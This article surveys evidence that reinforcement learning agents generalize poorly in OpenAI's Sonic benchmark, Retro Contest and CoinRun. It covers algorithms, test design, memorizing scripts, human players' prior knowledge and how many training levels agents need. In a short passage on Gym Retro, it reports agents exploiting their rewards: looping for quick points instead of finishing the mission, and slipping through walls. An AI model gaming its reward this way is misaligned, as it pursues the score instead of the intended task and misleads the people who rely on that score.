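# Evidence of poor generalization in OpenAI's reinforcement learning benchmarks: Sonic, CoinRun and Procgen

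## Training and testing a game-playing agent, and OpenAI's aim of one agent for many games

The Sonic benchmark, CoinRun and Procgen are tests of game-playing AI systems that OpenAI, an artificial intelligence company in San Francisco, published between April 2018 and December 2019. Each measures how well a system trained on some levels of a video game plays levels it has not seen. The systems use reinforcement learning (RL), in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn more reward. Agents generally did much worse on new levels than on the ones they had trained on. Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2020) found in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* that an agent could need as many as 10,000 training levels of a game before it played new levels equally well. These results are relevant to OpenAI's earlier aim of building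 a single agent able to master many games, which it described in 2016 as a major step towards general intelligence. Within a few years, the company was working mainly on language models, which learn from text.

### Learning one game

In *Sonic the Hedgehog*, a 1991 Sega game, the player guides a blue hedgehog to the right through a level full of ledges, levers and traps. *Gotta Learn Fast* (Nichol, Pfau and colleagues, 2018) turned the game into an RL environment, a simulated world with its own rules and rewards. About fifteen times a second, the agent (the program that plays the game) receives an observation, which is the screen image of 320 by 224 pixels. It responds with an action, some combination of the console's twelve buttons, though eight combinations cover nearly everything useful in Sonic. The game then advances one timestep, and the agent receives a reward, a number proportional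 to how far right Sonic has just moved and negative when he moves left. Each episode, or single run of play, lasts until Sonic reaches the end of the level, loses a life or uses up 4,500 timesteps, which is about five minutes.

An agent's policy is its rule for choosing actions based on its observations. In deep RL, the policy is a neural network that takes in pixels and outputs a probability or a score for each action. Training adjusts the network's weights to increase the return, which is the total reward over an episode. In this version of Sonic, completing a level earns a reward of 9,000 for distance, plus up to 1,000 for speed.

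The agent has to aim at the return because the next reward can mislead. In one underwater level the way forward leads left for a while, and an average player needs 20 to 30 seconds to get back to the total he had before the detour. An agent that cared only about the next timestep would press right against a wall until the time ran out. Most algorithms settle for something in between and weight later rewards less, by a discount factor γ (gamma) between 0 and 1. If r₁, r₂, r₃ are the rewards at successive timesteps, the discounted return is

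G = r₁ + γ·r₂ + γ²·r₃ + γ³·r₄ + …

Nichol and colleagues used a discount factor of 0.99 in their main experiments. With that factor, a reward 69 timesteps away, or under five seconds of Sonic, counts for half its value, and a reward 300 timesteps away, or 20 seconds, counts for about 5 percent. An agent trained this way can therefore barely take the underwater detour into account. Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2017) note in *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* that agents still tend to score better when they train on the discounted sum, even though researchers report the plain total.

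OpenAI's experiments relied mostly on its own algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization, or PPO. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues introduced it in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017), and *Beyond the Boundaries of Proximal Policy Optimization* (2024) counts it among the most popular methods of its type. PPO adjusts the policy directly. The current policy plays for a while, often in several copies of the game at once. For each action, the algorithm then estimates an advantage, meaning how much better things went afterwards than the network had predicted from that point. It makes actions with a positive advantage more probable and the others less probable. A batch of play is a reliable guide only to policies close to the one that produced it, and a large change can ruin a policy that was working. PPO therefore compares each action's new probability with its old one, and once the ratio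 has moved in the favoured direction by more than a set amount, usually 20 percent, further movement brings no gain. This cap lets the algorithm use the same batch several times. On seven simulated robot tasks, scored so that random behaviour gets 0 and the best result gets 1, Schulman and colleagues measured an average of 0.82 with the cap and −0.39 without it, though the second figure is negative because of a very poor result on a single task.

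Rainbow, from Google's laboratory DeepMind, trains a network to estimate the value of each available action, meaning the discounted return that would follow, and the agent takes the action with the highest estimate. Training moves each estimate towards the reward received plus the discounted estimate for the best next action. The agent also stores its last million timesteps and learns from them repeatedly, whereas PPO discards its data after each round. Rainbow inherited this scheme from the deep Q-network (DQN), DeepMind's earlier algorithm for Atari games. In *Rainbow*, Hessel, Modayil and colleagues (2017) added six known refinements to DQN, then removed them one at a time. The two that mattered most were replaying surprising moments more often and counting several steps of real reward before relying on an estimate. On a scale where random play scores 0 percent and a human expert scores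 100, the full combination reached a median of 223 percent across 57 Atari games, which *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) records as the best result on that benchmark at the time.

### Practice levels and test levels

In supervised learning, a network learns from labelled examples, such as photographs labelled with what they show. Researchers hold back part of their data and score the network only on that part. They do this because a large network can memorize the examples it trains on, so a perfect score on those examples does not show that it has learned to recognize dogs, for instance.

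RL agents can memorize too. In *A Study on Overfitting in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Vinyals and colleagues (2018) trained agents to collect good objects and avoid bad ones in small grid mazes, where the maximum return was 2.1. On the simplest mazes, the best agents reached that maximum in training whether they had 10 training mazes or 10,000. Their average return on unseen mazes was −0.1 after training on 10 mazes, 1.2 after 100, 2.0 after 1,000 and 2.1 after 10,000. In another version, the researchers randomly made each object in the training mazes good or bad, so there was nothing general to learn. Agents trained on 1,000 of these mazes still scored 2.0 on them, which they could only have done by memorizing them.

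Overfitting is the name for this: doing well on the training levels by means that fail on new ones. The usual measure of it is the generalization gap, which Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, write for a policy π as

gap(π) = average return of π on training levels − average return of π on test levels

For the maze agents, the gap is 2.2 after 10 practice mazes and zero after 10,000. Kirk and colleagues warn against relying on the gap alone. A policy that presses buttons at random has a gap of about zero because it does equally badly in training and testing, and a test set that is easier than the training set will hide a weakness. They recommend looking at the test score first and using the gap as a supplement.

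The gap also depends on what the researcher puts in the test set, and researchers use the word "generalization" for very different kinds of test. The mildest kind uses new levels of the same game, which keep the rules and appearance but change the layout. In CoinRun and Procgen, the same algorithm generates the training and test levels, so both come from the same distribution.

An agent has to generalize further to play a different game with similar rules. In *Generalization and Regularization in DQN*, Farebrother, Machado and Bowling (2018) tested something close to this, using the alternative modes that Atari's designers built into their games. They trained DQN on the standard version of Freeway, in which a chicken crosses a busy road, and then tested it in a mode where the vehicles can switch between two speeds. It scored 15.8, against 29.9 for an agent trained in that mode from random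 weights. In a Space Invaders mode where the player's shields slide from side to side, DQN trained on the standard version scored 259 points, against 754 for an agent trained in that mode. Moving up while avoiding cars would work in any mode of Freeway, but DQN does not seem to have learned to do that.

A still harder test is an unrelated task, such as booking a flight after practising racing games. Neither the rules nor the images carry over, so anything useful would have to be quite abstract, such as a habit of exploring sensibly or of reading instructions on the screen. Kirk and colleagues doubt that "improving generalization" is a well-defined goal without further qualification, since what helps in one setting may hurt in another. Still, it seems reasonable to treat failure on new levels as a sign that an agent would do badly on the harder tests, though success on new levels is much weaker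 evidence that it would do well.

Researchers must also decide whether the agent may practise on the test material. In a zero-shot test, it may not. Otherwise, researchers allow some fine-tuning, which is further training of the same network on the new task, and measure how fast the agent improves. The Sonic benchmark allows a limited amount of fine-tuning, while the generalization tests in CoinRun and Procgen are zero-shot.

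### Atari scores and the memorized playthrough

For most of the 2010s, the standard benchmark for RL was the Arcade Learning Environment, a collection of several dozen Atari 2600 games. Researchers trained an agent on a game and reported its score on that same game. Nichol and colleagues described this as a tendency in RL research to "train on the test set".

Researchers had a reason for scoring agents on the games they trained on. The textbook formulation of RL has no separate test, as Zhang and colleagues point out, because the agent is supposed to keep learning for as long as it acts. Following this view, Machado and colleagues recommended the average score over the last episodes of training as the standard measure. Schulman and colleagues had scored PPO on Atari in much the same way. The first researchers to use the Atari collection chose their algorithm's settings on a few games and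 then used the same settings on the others. However, the agent still learned each of those other games from scratch before they scored it. This method guarded against settings that suited only a few games, but it could not detect a policy that worked in only one playthrough.

Atari research could therefore support only a claim about algorithms. Rainbow used identical settings for all 57 games but trained a new network for each. DeepMind (2016) reported human-level scores on almost all the Atari games and added, as a further achievement, that it could train one network on several of them. In 2020, DeepMind's Agent57 reached superhuman play on all 57 games with one algorithm, but MIT Technology Review judged it still not versatile enough.

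The Atari console had no source of random numbers, and neither did the emulator that researchers used, so each game always began in the same state and the same button presses always led to the same outcome. A player could therefore succeed without looking at the screen, by finding a good sequence of presses and repeating it. Some of the researchers behind the Arcade Learning Environment wrote a program called the Brute that does this. It keeps a tree of every sequence it has tried, follows the best one so far and occasionally inserts a random press to look for a better one. In a 2015 comparison, it beat the best learning method of the time on 45 of 55 games.

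Machado and colleagues proposed a remedy called sticky actions. At every timestep, the game has a 25 percent chance of repeating the agent's previous action instead of carrying out the new one. An agent that responds to the screen can correct for the repeated action a moment later, but an agent that replays a memorized sequence cannot recover as easily. If the sequence calls for twenty changes of action, the chance that all twenty take effect on time is about 0.3 percent. Machado and colleagues ran the Brute and DQN on five games with and without sticky actions.

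| Game | Brute, no randomness | Brute, sticky actions | DQN, no randomness | DQN, sticky actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,909 | 308 | 3,501 | 3,123 |
| Beam Rider | 1,132 | 428 | 4,687 | 4,552 |
| Freeway | 1.1 | 0.0 | 32.2 | 31.6 |
| Seaquest | 621 | 81 | 1,397 | 1,431 |
| Space Invaders | 1,432 | 148 | 673 | 687 |

The Brute's performance collapsed, while DQN's barely changed. DQN had learned to play in the sense that its actions depended on what was on the screen rather than following a memorized sequence. The comparison shows no more than that, because a network can respond to the screen and still have learned only the few thousand screens that one level produces.

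The maze experiments support this. Zhang and colleagues added sticky actions during training, and the agents still fitted mazes with random rewards almost perfectly. They then tested agents trained without sticky actions by turning sticky actions on in the practice mazes. Agents that failed badly on unseen mazes still scored high, and scores barely differed between agents trained on 10 mazes and those trained on 10,000. The reason appears to be that a repeated action shifts the agent by a square or so, and image-processing networks tolerate small shifts without special training. Random starting positions did little better. OpenAI's CoinRun paper, *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018), cites these findings. Cobbe and colleagues later wrote that sticky actions "only superficially address" the problem because the agent still encounters nearly the same states, and they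 supported this with an experiment on fixed sequences of levels.

Rainbow may have had the same weakness. When Hessel and colleagues started each game from a point in a human expert's play, the agent's median score fell from 223 to 153 percent. They took the difference as a sign of how far the agent had overfitted to its own habitual routes. Zhang and colleagues concluded that even noisy games need separate training and test levels.

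### The case for a generalist agent

OpenAI (2016) set out its technical goals on 20 June 2016 in a document signed by Ilya Sutskever, Greg Brockman, Sam Altman and Elon Musk. It planned to measure its progress by how well an agent did what its user intended "in a wide range of environments", including games, robotics and language tasks. Goal 4 was to "Solve a wide variety of games using a single agent". OpenAI reasoned that games are small worlds that differ greatly from one another, so an agent that could learn them quickly would need some general ability. It expected the goal to require advances in generative models, which learn to produce data such as images or text, as well as in RL. It listed a household robot and an agent that understands language as separate projects.

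OpenAI stated its aim of one agent for many games most fully in *Universe* (2016), published on 5 December. It announced a platform that let an agent use a computer as a person does, by viewing the pixels on the screen and operating a virtual keyboard and mouse. The platform launched with a thousand environments, from browser games to web forms. OpenAI wanted a single agent that could "flexibly apply its past experience" to master unfamiliar environments quickly, which it said would be "a major step towards general intelligence". MIT Technology Review reported that Sutskever, then OpenAI's research director, also wanted agents that learn many tasks and apply what they have learned in one setting to another.

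The aim grew out of a complaint that agents started from scratch on every task and had to "twitch randomly through tens of millions of trials" until something worked. AlphaGo, DeepMind's program, had beaten a world champion at Go but could do nothing with the rules of another board game. On this account, such systems lacked experience they could bring to a new task. The proposed remedy was to train an agent on a wide enough range of tasks for it to build up knowledge of the world and reusable ways of solving problems. Clark (2016), who was then working at OpenAI, concluded in *Issue 19* of his newsletter that the new battleground was "environments and computation, rather than static datasets".

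Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, also called transfer learning, the carrying over of skills from one problem to another, "the key to actually general intelligence". Andrey Kurenkov, a graduate student at Stanford, quoted him in The Gradient's *How to fix reinforcement learning* (2018) and agreed that learning from scratch was the basic flaw. People learning a new board game read the rules or guess at them from games they already know, and nobody works out the object of the game from the score alone. Kurenkov wanted agents to receive goals and instructions as well as rewards, and to learn how to learn from related tasks. He and OpenAI differed over where prior knowledge should come from, and in 2016 OpenAI's main answer was more environments.

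That answer was based on expectation, since nobody had yet shown that an agent trained on a thousand games would learn anything useful for the next one. OpenAI acknowledged that an agent able to solve Universe was far outside the reach of current techniques. Only a tenth of the thousand browser games it released came with a reward signal. On some of the web tasks, RL agents struggled to find any rewarding behaviour, and the team got results by training the network to imitate recorded human play. Andrej Karpathy, who worked on those web tasks, later judged that the effort had come too early. The announcement also promised a transfer learning benchmark within weeks, so that researchers could see whether they were making progress on general problem-solving. Sixteen months later OpenAI released the Sonic benchmark, which tests transfer within a single family of games.

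## The Sonic benchmark and the Retro Contest, April to June 2018

OpenAI released the Sonic benchmark on 5 April 2018 and launched a public competition, the Retro Contest, with it. Both ran on Gym Retro, new software that turns old console games into RL environments. OpenAI's announcement, *Retro Contest* (2018), described Gym Retro as the company's second attempt at a large collection of environments and said it had not got good results from the first, Universe. Universe games ran only at human playing speed and did not pause while the agent chose its action. Universe also had to infer the game's state from the screen image, which made it unreliable.

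Gym Retro runs each game in an emulator, a program that imitates the console. The game pauses until the agent acts, and Gym Retro reads the score or the character's position directly from the console's memory. To add a game, a researcher needs its program code, a saved starting point for each level, the memory locations of the useful numbers, and rules for the reward and the end of an episode.

The initial release covered 30 Sega games and 62 Atari games. Seven weeks later, OpenAI's *Gym Retro* (2018) raised the total to more than 1,000. OpenAI called generalizing between levels of one game "the easier problem" and looked forward to sharing progress over the next year on the harder one, generalizing between games. PPO already did well at games such as the shooter Gradius, where points come often and survival depends on quick reactions. Existing algorithms struggled with games that require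 planning more than a few seconds ahead, as many of the thousand do. Reward was a problem too. In Cheese Cat-Astrophe and Blades of Vengeance, agents rewarded for points got stuck in loops that yielded points quickly, and never went on with the mission. Even in Sonic, one PPO agent learned to slip through walls to get further right.

### Forty-seven levels for training and eleven for testing

Earlier attempts to transfer learning from one Atari game to another had mostly produced small gains. Nichol and colleagues suspected that Atari games have too little in common for large gains. They wanted tasks as difficult as Atari games but much more alike, so they chose *Sonic the Hedgehog* and two of its sequels, which share nearly all their rules and controls. Each game is divided into zones with their own scenery and objects, and each zone has one or more acts, which arrange the zone's scenery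 and objects in different layouts. Each act is one level in the benchmark.

Nichol and colleagues used 58 levels, leaving out those that were only boss fights or did not suit the reward for moving right. To make the test set, they randomly picked zones with more than one act and took one act from each. This gave 11 test levels and left 47 for training. The test levels therefore mostly contain scenery and objects that the agent saw in training, and only the layout is new.

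Researchers may use the training levels as much or as little as they like. The agent then plays each test level for 1 million timesteps, or about 18 hours, and keeps learning as it plays. It may not carry anything over from one test level to the next. Its score on a level is the average return over all the episodes in those 18 hours, including the poor early ones, and its overall score is the mean for the 11 levels. Time is limited because an agent with unlimited time could learn every test level from scratch, without needing earlier experience. Nichol and colleagues meant the test to be easier than a zero-shot test and harder than the usual practice of training on a level for as long as it takes.

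A million timesteps is still long enough to memorize much of a level, and Nichol and colleagues acknowledged that mastering a Sonic level involves some memorization. They therefore included a version of sticky actions, in which a new action takes effect a sixtieth of a second late a quarter of the time. They also wrote a script, JERK (for "Just Enough Retained Knowledge"), to test how well memorization alone would perform.

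JERK has no neural network and does not use the screen image. It runs right for 100 timesteps, jumping at random. If its total reward has not increased, it runs left for 70 timesteps, still jumping, and then tries again. After each episode, it stores the button presses up to the point of highest return. In later episodes it either explores in the same way or replays the best sequence so far. The probability of a replay starts at 25 percent and reaches 100 percent three quarters of the way through the million timesteps. Because of the random delays, the same presses do not always have the same result, so JERK keeps a running average of the return from each sequence. It is related to the Brute, the program that played Atari games by memorizing sequences of actions.

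### What the training levels were worth

Nichol and colleagues ran PPO and Rainbow on the test levels starting either from random weights or from weights learned through joint training, in which a single policy learns all the training levels at once. They then fine-tuned the jointly trained network on each of the 11 test levels separately. For PPO's joint training, they ran 188 copies of the game in parallel, four for each training level. At every update they averaged the weight changes computed from all the copies, so that no level could dominate. Everything else about the test stayed the same, so any difference in score must come from the starting weights.

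During training, both algorithms earned reward only for getting further right than they had already been in that episode. They therefore lost no reward for turning back, which raised Rainbow's scores considerably. The benchmark's scoring did not change.

Four people also took the test. They practised on the training levels for two hours and then played each test level for one hour.

| Player | Experience of the training levels | Average score over the test | Score at the end of the test |
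|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | none | 1,489 | 1,755 |
| JERK | none | 1,904 | 2,307 |
| Rainbow | none | 2,749 | 3,706 |
| Joint Rainbow | joint training | 2,969 | 3,704 |
| Joint PPO | joint training | 3,128 | 3,926 |
| Humans | two hours | 7,438 | not reported |

Joint training doubled PPO's score and helped on ten of the eleven levels. OpenAI said this showed that transfer learning "can have a large and reliable effect". However, PPO from scratch was a weak baseline, since a script that ignores the screen beat it. Rainbow from scratch came within 14 percent of joint PPO over the whole test and within 6 percent by the end. Rainbow gained little from joint training, and its two versions performed equally well by the end of the million timesteps. Nichol and colleagues said that their best results with transfer were not much better than their best without it.

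The gains were also very uneven. About a third of PPO's total improvement came from a single level, Act 2 of the Green Hill Zone, where joint training raised the score from 2,478 to 8,769, slightly above the human average of 8,166. On Act 3 of the Star Light Zone, joint training lowered the score from 2,134 to 1,445, although the jointly trained network did well on the zone's other two acts, scoring 6,364 and 8,336. It had evidently learned things about those two layouts that did not help, and may have hurt, in a third layout made from the same parts. JERK scored 2,634 on that level, more than any of the four learning agents, and also beat all four on two other levels.

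To measure the effect of longer joint training, Nichol and colleagues saved the network at intervals and fine-tuned each saved version on the test levels. PPO kept improving on the training levels for hundreds of millions of timesteps, but after about 50 million, or roughly 20 hours of play on each of the 47 levels, further training no longer raised the fine-tuned test scores. The zero-shot score rose even less and barely changed after the first few million timesteps.

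This is the clearest evidence of overfitting in the Sonic results. Training and test scores are hard to compare directly because the 11 test levels may be harder or easier than the other 47. But the difficulty of the levels did not change during training, so it cannot explain why the training score kept rising while the test score stopped.

Eight months later, in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, OpenAI wrote that its Sonic agents had been "great at the training levels" but poor on the test levels without fine-tuning. The published scores support only part of this. At the end of joint training, PPO averaged 5,084 out of a possible 10,000 on the training levels. It scored above 9,000 on nine of them, which means it reached the end nearly every time. On 16 others it averaged less than 3,000, so it typically got less than a third of the way. Its best score was 9,918, on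 Hidden Palace, and its worst was 1,088, on Act 2 of Sandopolis. On the underwater level with the long detour to the left, it scored 1,338. Joint Rainbow did worse, averaging 3,152.

The agents therefore never learned to play many of the training levels, and what they learned on the others often failed to carry over to new levels. Only the second weakness is a failure of generalization, and the benchmark is not well suited to measuring it. With just 47 training levels, Nichol and colleagues could not find out whether more would have helped, and few other Sonic levels were left to add. OpenAI's next benchmark, CoinRun, dealt with the shortage by generating levels algorithmically.

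### The contest

The Retro Contest ran from 5 April to 5 June 2018. Contestants could train on any data they liked, including recordings OpenAI supplied of people completing Sonic levels. OpenAI then ran each submission for a million timesteps on levels it had made for the contest, so nobody could have practised on them. OpenAI reported on 22 June that 923 teams had registered and 229 had submitted a solution (*Retro Contest*, 2018).

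During the two-month contest, a public leaderboard showed each team's score on five rough levels that OpenAI had made with a level editor. Teams submitted about 20 times each on average and could watch videos of their agents playing, so they could easily tune an agent to those five levels. OpenAI had foreseen this, so for the final it took the latest submission from each of the ten leading entrants and ran it three times on each of 11 new levels made by skilled designers. The ranking changed only slightly, which suggests that tuning to the leaderboard had not distorted it badly.

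Dharmaraja, a team of six that included researchers from Alibaba and Nanjing University, placed first among 229 teams with 4,692 points. This was 15 percent more than the 4,070 points that OpenAI's published baseline, joint PPO, scored on the same levels. The team modified joint PPO by giving the network colour images instead of grey ones, allowing a few more button combinations, and adding a reward for reaching parts of the level that the agent had not yet seen. It also tried object-recognition software and some tricks specific to Sonic, without success.

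Alibaba Cloud Developer's *How We Won OpenAI's Retro Contest*, a condensed version of the team's account, describes how the team trained one network on all 58 levels for about 1.2 billion frames, until it averaged around 5,500. The team then fine-tuned a separate copy for each level and used imitation to combine what the 58 copies had learned into a single network, which averaged about 7,300 on the training levels. Even so, the team submitted the earlier network because it doubted that the combined one would be stable on levels it had not seen. Nobody seems to have tested whether this doubt was justified, but the team clearly did not think a high training score was a good reason to expect a high test score.

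A pair of graduate students in Beijing who called themselves "mistake" came second with 4,446. Their agent was a version of Rainbow with one more network layer and better settings. It used no training levels and learned every test level from scratch. They had tried joint training, but it lowered their scores. Their agent began each level far behind Dharmaraja's and then closed most of the gap, even though it ran out of its 12 hours of computing time before the million timesteps were over. Alexandre Borghi came third with 4,430, using another variant of joint PPO. He had added training levels from Sonic games for other consoles, changed the network and adjusted the fine-tuning stage, whose first 150,000 timesteps had sometimes made the agent worse.

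OpenAI was glad that several of the leading entries used transfer learning and surprised that some were only tuned versions of its baselines. It was also reassured that the winning methods were general, which suggested to it that "one can't cheat through this problem". That conclusion is reasonable for Sonic-specific tricks. But the contest was supposed to reward agents for using past experience, and an agent with none finished 246 points behind the winner. A million timesteps on each test level seems to have been enough for good learning from scratch to make up for most of the advantage of transfer.

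A contestant's report, *OpenAI Retro Contest Analysis* (2018), gives similar evidence. The contestant submitted the unaltered JERK script to the leaderboard, where it outscored their few runs of PPO and Rainbow. Four small changes then raised JERK's best score from 3,815 to 4,308: the script ran right for longer at a time, replayed stored sequences more often, held its jumps for longer, and kept running right instead of standing still when a stored sequence ended. Some further changes raised the score to 4,371. These scores are the best of a handful of runs on the five easy leaderboard levels. They aren't evidence of how JERK would have done in the final, but they show that a program that doesn't use the screen image could be competitive with standard RL algorithms on levels new to both.

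The contest scores are not directly comparable with those in the Sonic paper. Both use the same scale and come from 11 levels, but the paper's test levels are from the original games, while the finalists played on OpenAI's new ones. The new levels were evidently easier for RL agents. Rainbow scored 3,498 on them, against 2,749 in the paper, and joint PPO and joint Rainbow also scored about 30 percent higher. The 50 percent gap between the winner's 4,692 and the paper's 3,128 for joint PPO therefore overstates how much the contest improved the state of the art. The human average of 7,438 also comes from the paper's levels, so it can't be used to measure how far the winner was behind people.

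OpenAI announced that it would hold another round "in a few months" and hoped that more unusual approaches would succeed, but that round does not seem to have taken place. In 2020, OpenAI helped to organize a competition on generalization at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, using Procgen instead of Sonic. The company had already written in *Procgen Benchmark* that the Retro Contest led it to appreciate "how hard RL generalization can be". The code of *Gym Retro* has been read-only since 29 May 2026. The Farama Foundation, which maintains open-source RL software, develops a successor called Stable-Retro.

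### The human players and what they already knew

In the Sonic paper, the four human players averaged more than 6,000 on every test level, while joint PPO did so on only one. The players also had far less practice. They had an hour on each test level, or about 54,000 timesteps, which is roughly a twentieth of what the agents had. Before the test, the players had spent two hours on the training levels, whereas joint PPO had trained for 50 million timesteps, which would take a person 39 days without sleep. Four players is a small sample, but the difference is so large that a larger one would be very unlikely to reverse it.

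The agents may have scored lower because they learn badly, because they started with much less knowledge than the human players, or for both reasons. The players already knew that things fall, that spikes hurt and that a ledge will bear a character's weight, and they may well have played similar games. The agents had to learn all this from pixels and rewards.

Two months before the Sonic benchmark appeared, Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) tried to measure how much such knowledge helps players in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*. They built a small platform game in which the player must take a key to a door, climbing ladders and avoiding spikes and an angry pink creature. They then made several versions of the game, each of which made some familiar cue useless. The layout, rules and shortest route stayed the same in every version below except the one that changed how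 ladders work. For each version, the researchers recruited 120 people online and told them to finish as quickly as possible, without explaining the goal.

| Version of the game | Average time (minutes) | Average deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| Ladders that require an unfamiliar sequence of keys | 3.6 | 6 |
| Objects drawn as plain coloured blocks | 4.3 | 11.1 |
| Empty space filled with patterns resembling ladders and platforms | 4.7 | 10.7 |
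| Misleading pictures, such as spikes drawn as ice cream | 6.1 | 13.7 |
| The same patterns, with every platform and ladder looking different | 7.6 | 14.8 |
| Coloured blocks everywhere, so that real objects do not stand out | 7.7 | 20.2 |
| All these visual cues hidden together | about 20 | about 40 |

In the original game, nearly every player went to the key before the door, but only 42 of the 120 did when both were plain blocks. Knowing what a key is for mattered less than two more general assumptions: that things which stand out are worth a visit, and that things which look alike behave alike. With all the cues hidden, people wandered almost at random, and many said they could finish only by memorizing the game. Because so many gave up, Dubey and colleagues had to raise the pay from $1 to $2.25, and 20 minutes probably understates the difficulty.

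To test whether the redrawn games were just harder to see, Dubey and colleagues gave similar versions of a smaller game to an RL agent, since they could not train an agent to play the full game. They used an algorithm that adds a reward for curiosity, because standard ones made no progress. Hiding the meaning of objects, the objects themselves or the look of the platforms made no significant difference to the agent, but it needed nearly twice as many timesteps when similar things no longer looked alike. The researchers think the assumption that similar things look alike is built into the structure of image-processing networks, so even an agent that starts from random weights has some prior knowledge. However, they averaged only the runs in which the agent finished the game.

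The smaller game also allows a rough comparison of people and agents. People finished it in about 3,000 actions, or about 6,500 when new textures hid what things were. The agent took around 4 million either way. Removing the visual cues cut the human advantage from about 1,300 times to about 600 times, which leaves most of it unexplained. But players could still rely on their knowledge of gravity, the usual meaning of the arrow keys and the expectation that a game has a goal. When the researchers turned the full game on its side, or reversed its keys, the average time rose from 1.8 minutes to about 3. No version could remove everything a person knows, so the experiment cannot show how much of the human advantage comes from prior knowledge and how much from a better way of learning.

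The human score in the Sonic paper is a fair measure of how far the agents were from human ability, but it doesn't show how fast a good learner could pick up Sonic from nothing, because people bring prior knowledge to the game. Dubey and colleagues concluded that RL agents should not learn every task from scratch, and that researchers should either build prior knowledge into them or find ways for them to accumulate it. Joint training on 47 Sonic levels was an attempt at the second approach.

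The same researchers found that prior knowledge can also hurt performance in another game. It showed a robot and a princess, with rewards hidden in the empty space around them. All 30 people who played it assumed the princess was the goal and went straight to her, which ended the game. An agent that pressed keys at random collected almost four times as much reward.

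## CoinRun, December 2018: counting the levels an agent needs

In December 2018, OpenAI released CoinRun, a simple game with practically unlimited levels, compared with Sonic's 47 training levels. For *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, OpenAI researchers trained the same kind of agent for the same length of time on different numbers of levels, starting at 100, and measured how often each agent completed levels it had never played.

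### A game with four billion levels

In CoinRun, the agent controls a character who starts at the far left of a level and has to reach a single coin at the far right. Touching any of the moving or stationary obstacles in between kills the character. The coin gives the only reward, which is always the same size. An episode ends when the character collects the coin or dies, or after 1,000 timesteps. The average return therefore measures the share of levels the agent completes, which is easier to interpret than a Sonic score.

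The researchers deliberately made CoinRun easier than Sonic so that existing algorithms could play nearly all of it well, given enough levels and training. In CoinRun, unlike in Sonic, an agent that fails on new levels has usually mastered the ones it trained on.

A program builds each level from a seed, a number that determines all its random choices, so the same seed always produces the same level. There are 2³² seeds, or about 4.3 billion, and a training set of 500 levels is a list of 500 seeds. The program first picks one of three difficulty settings with equal probability. The setting affects how many sections the level has, how long and high they are, and how often obstacles appear. Mixing difficulties helps the agent start learning, because it gets no reward until it reaches a coin, and an untrained agent is presumably much more likely to do that by luck on an easy level than on a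 hard one.

At each timestep, the agent sees a 64 by 64 pixel colour image centred on the character. To play well, it also needs to know how fast the character is moving, which a single image does not show, so the researchers painted two small squares in the corner of the image, one for horizontal and one for vertical speed. Agents could instead work out the speed from several recent images or with a memory, but they learned more slowly and did somewhat worse on new levels.

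### From 100 levels to an unlimited supply

The main experiment used nine agents. Eight trained on fixed sets of 100, 500, 1,000, 2,000, 4,000, 8,000, 12,000 and 16,000 levels, playing a random level from their set in each episode. The ninth played a level generated from a new random seed in each episode. All nine trained with PPO for 256 million timesteps. The researchers then tested each agent zero-shot, averaging its results over 10,000 episodes. They ran the experiment five times for each of two networks, with new training sets each time, and so trained 90 agents in all.

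The smaller network, Nature-CNN, has three image-processing layers and is the one DeepMind used for Atari games. IMPALA-CNN, from a later DeepMind system, is considerably deeper. Both agents used a discount factor of 0.999, because even a perfect player needs 50 to 500 timesteps to finish a level. At 0.999, a coin 500 timesteps away keeps 61 percent of its value, compared with less than 1 percent at the 0.99 OpenAI had used for Sonic.

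In the first version of the paper, the test levels were all of the highest difficulty, while the training levels were a mixture. Some of the gap between training and test results in its graphs therefore reflects harder levels, not overfitting. The figures below are the percentages of episodes in which the agent reached the coin. They come from the 2019 revision, which uses the same mixture of difficulties for training and testing.

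| Training levels | Nature-CNN, training | Nature-CNN, test | IMPALA-CNN, training | IMPALA-CNN, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.5 | 66.8 | 99.4 | 66.6 |
| 500 | 97.9 | 70.5 | 99.2 | 80.3 |
| 2,000 | 92.7 | 75.6 | 97.8 | 90.9 |
| 4,000 | 90.2 | 78.4 | 97.7 | 95.9 |
| 16,000 | 89.2 | 87.6 | 98.0 | 97.8 |
| Unlimited | 90.9 | 90.0 | 98.1 | 98.3 |

With 500 training levels, the IMPALA-CNN agent failed in less than 1 percent of episodes on those levels and about 20 percent on new ones. The difference is too large to be due to chance, since the standard deviation across the five runs never exceeded 2.3 points. The failure rate on new levels fell to 9 percent with 2,000 training levels and 4 percent with 4,000.

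OpenAI reported substantial overfitting below 4,000 training levels, but that number depends heavily on the network. IMPALA-CNN's gap between training and test scores was under two points at 4,000 levels, while Nature-CNN needed 16,000 to get that close. About a third of the narrowing in Nature-CNN's gap came from a falling training score. Nature-CNN could memorize 100 levels almost perfectly, but it completed only nine levels in ten when trained on an unlimited supply. IMPALA-CNN did slightly better than that on new levels after training on just 2,000, so past a certain point a better network helped more than any number of extra levels.

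When trained on 100 levels, the two networks did equally badly on new ones. With every training set bigger than that, IMPALA-CNN, the larger network, did better, although one might have expected it to overfit more because it can memorize more. An even larger version, with five blocks of layers instead of three and twice as many channels in each layer, did better still. The researchers found diminishing returns beyond that size, while training time rose sharply.

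### Five thousand attempts at each level

All nine agents had the same amount of practice, so they differed only in how often they repeated a level. An episode lasts about 100 timesteps on average, according to OpenAI's announcement of *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*. The number of times an agent plays each of its N training levels is then roughly

256,000,000 ÷ (100 × N)

An agent with 100 levels plays each one about 25,600 times, an agent with 500 levels about 5,120 times, and an agent with 16,000 levels about 160 times. The announcement gives the range as "thousands to millions", which does not match its own figures. The agent with an unlimited supply plays between two and three million levels, nearly all of them once. That is less than a thousandth of the levels that exist, so it can have seen hardly any of its test levels during training.

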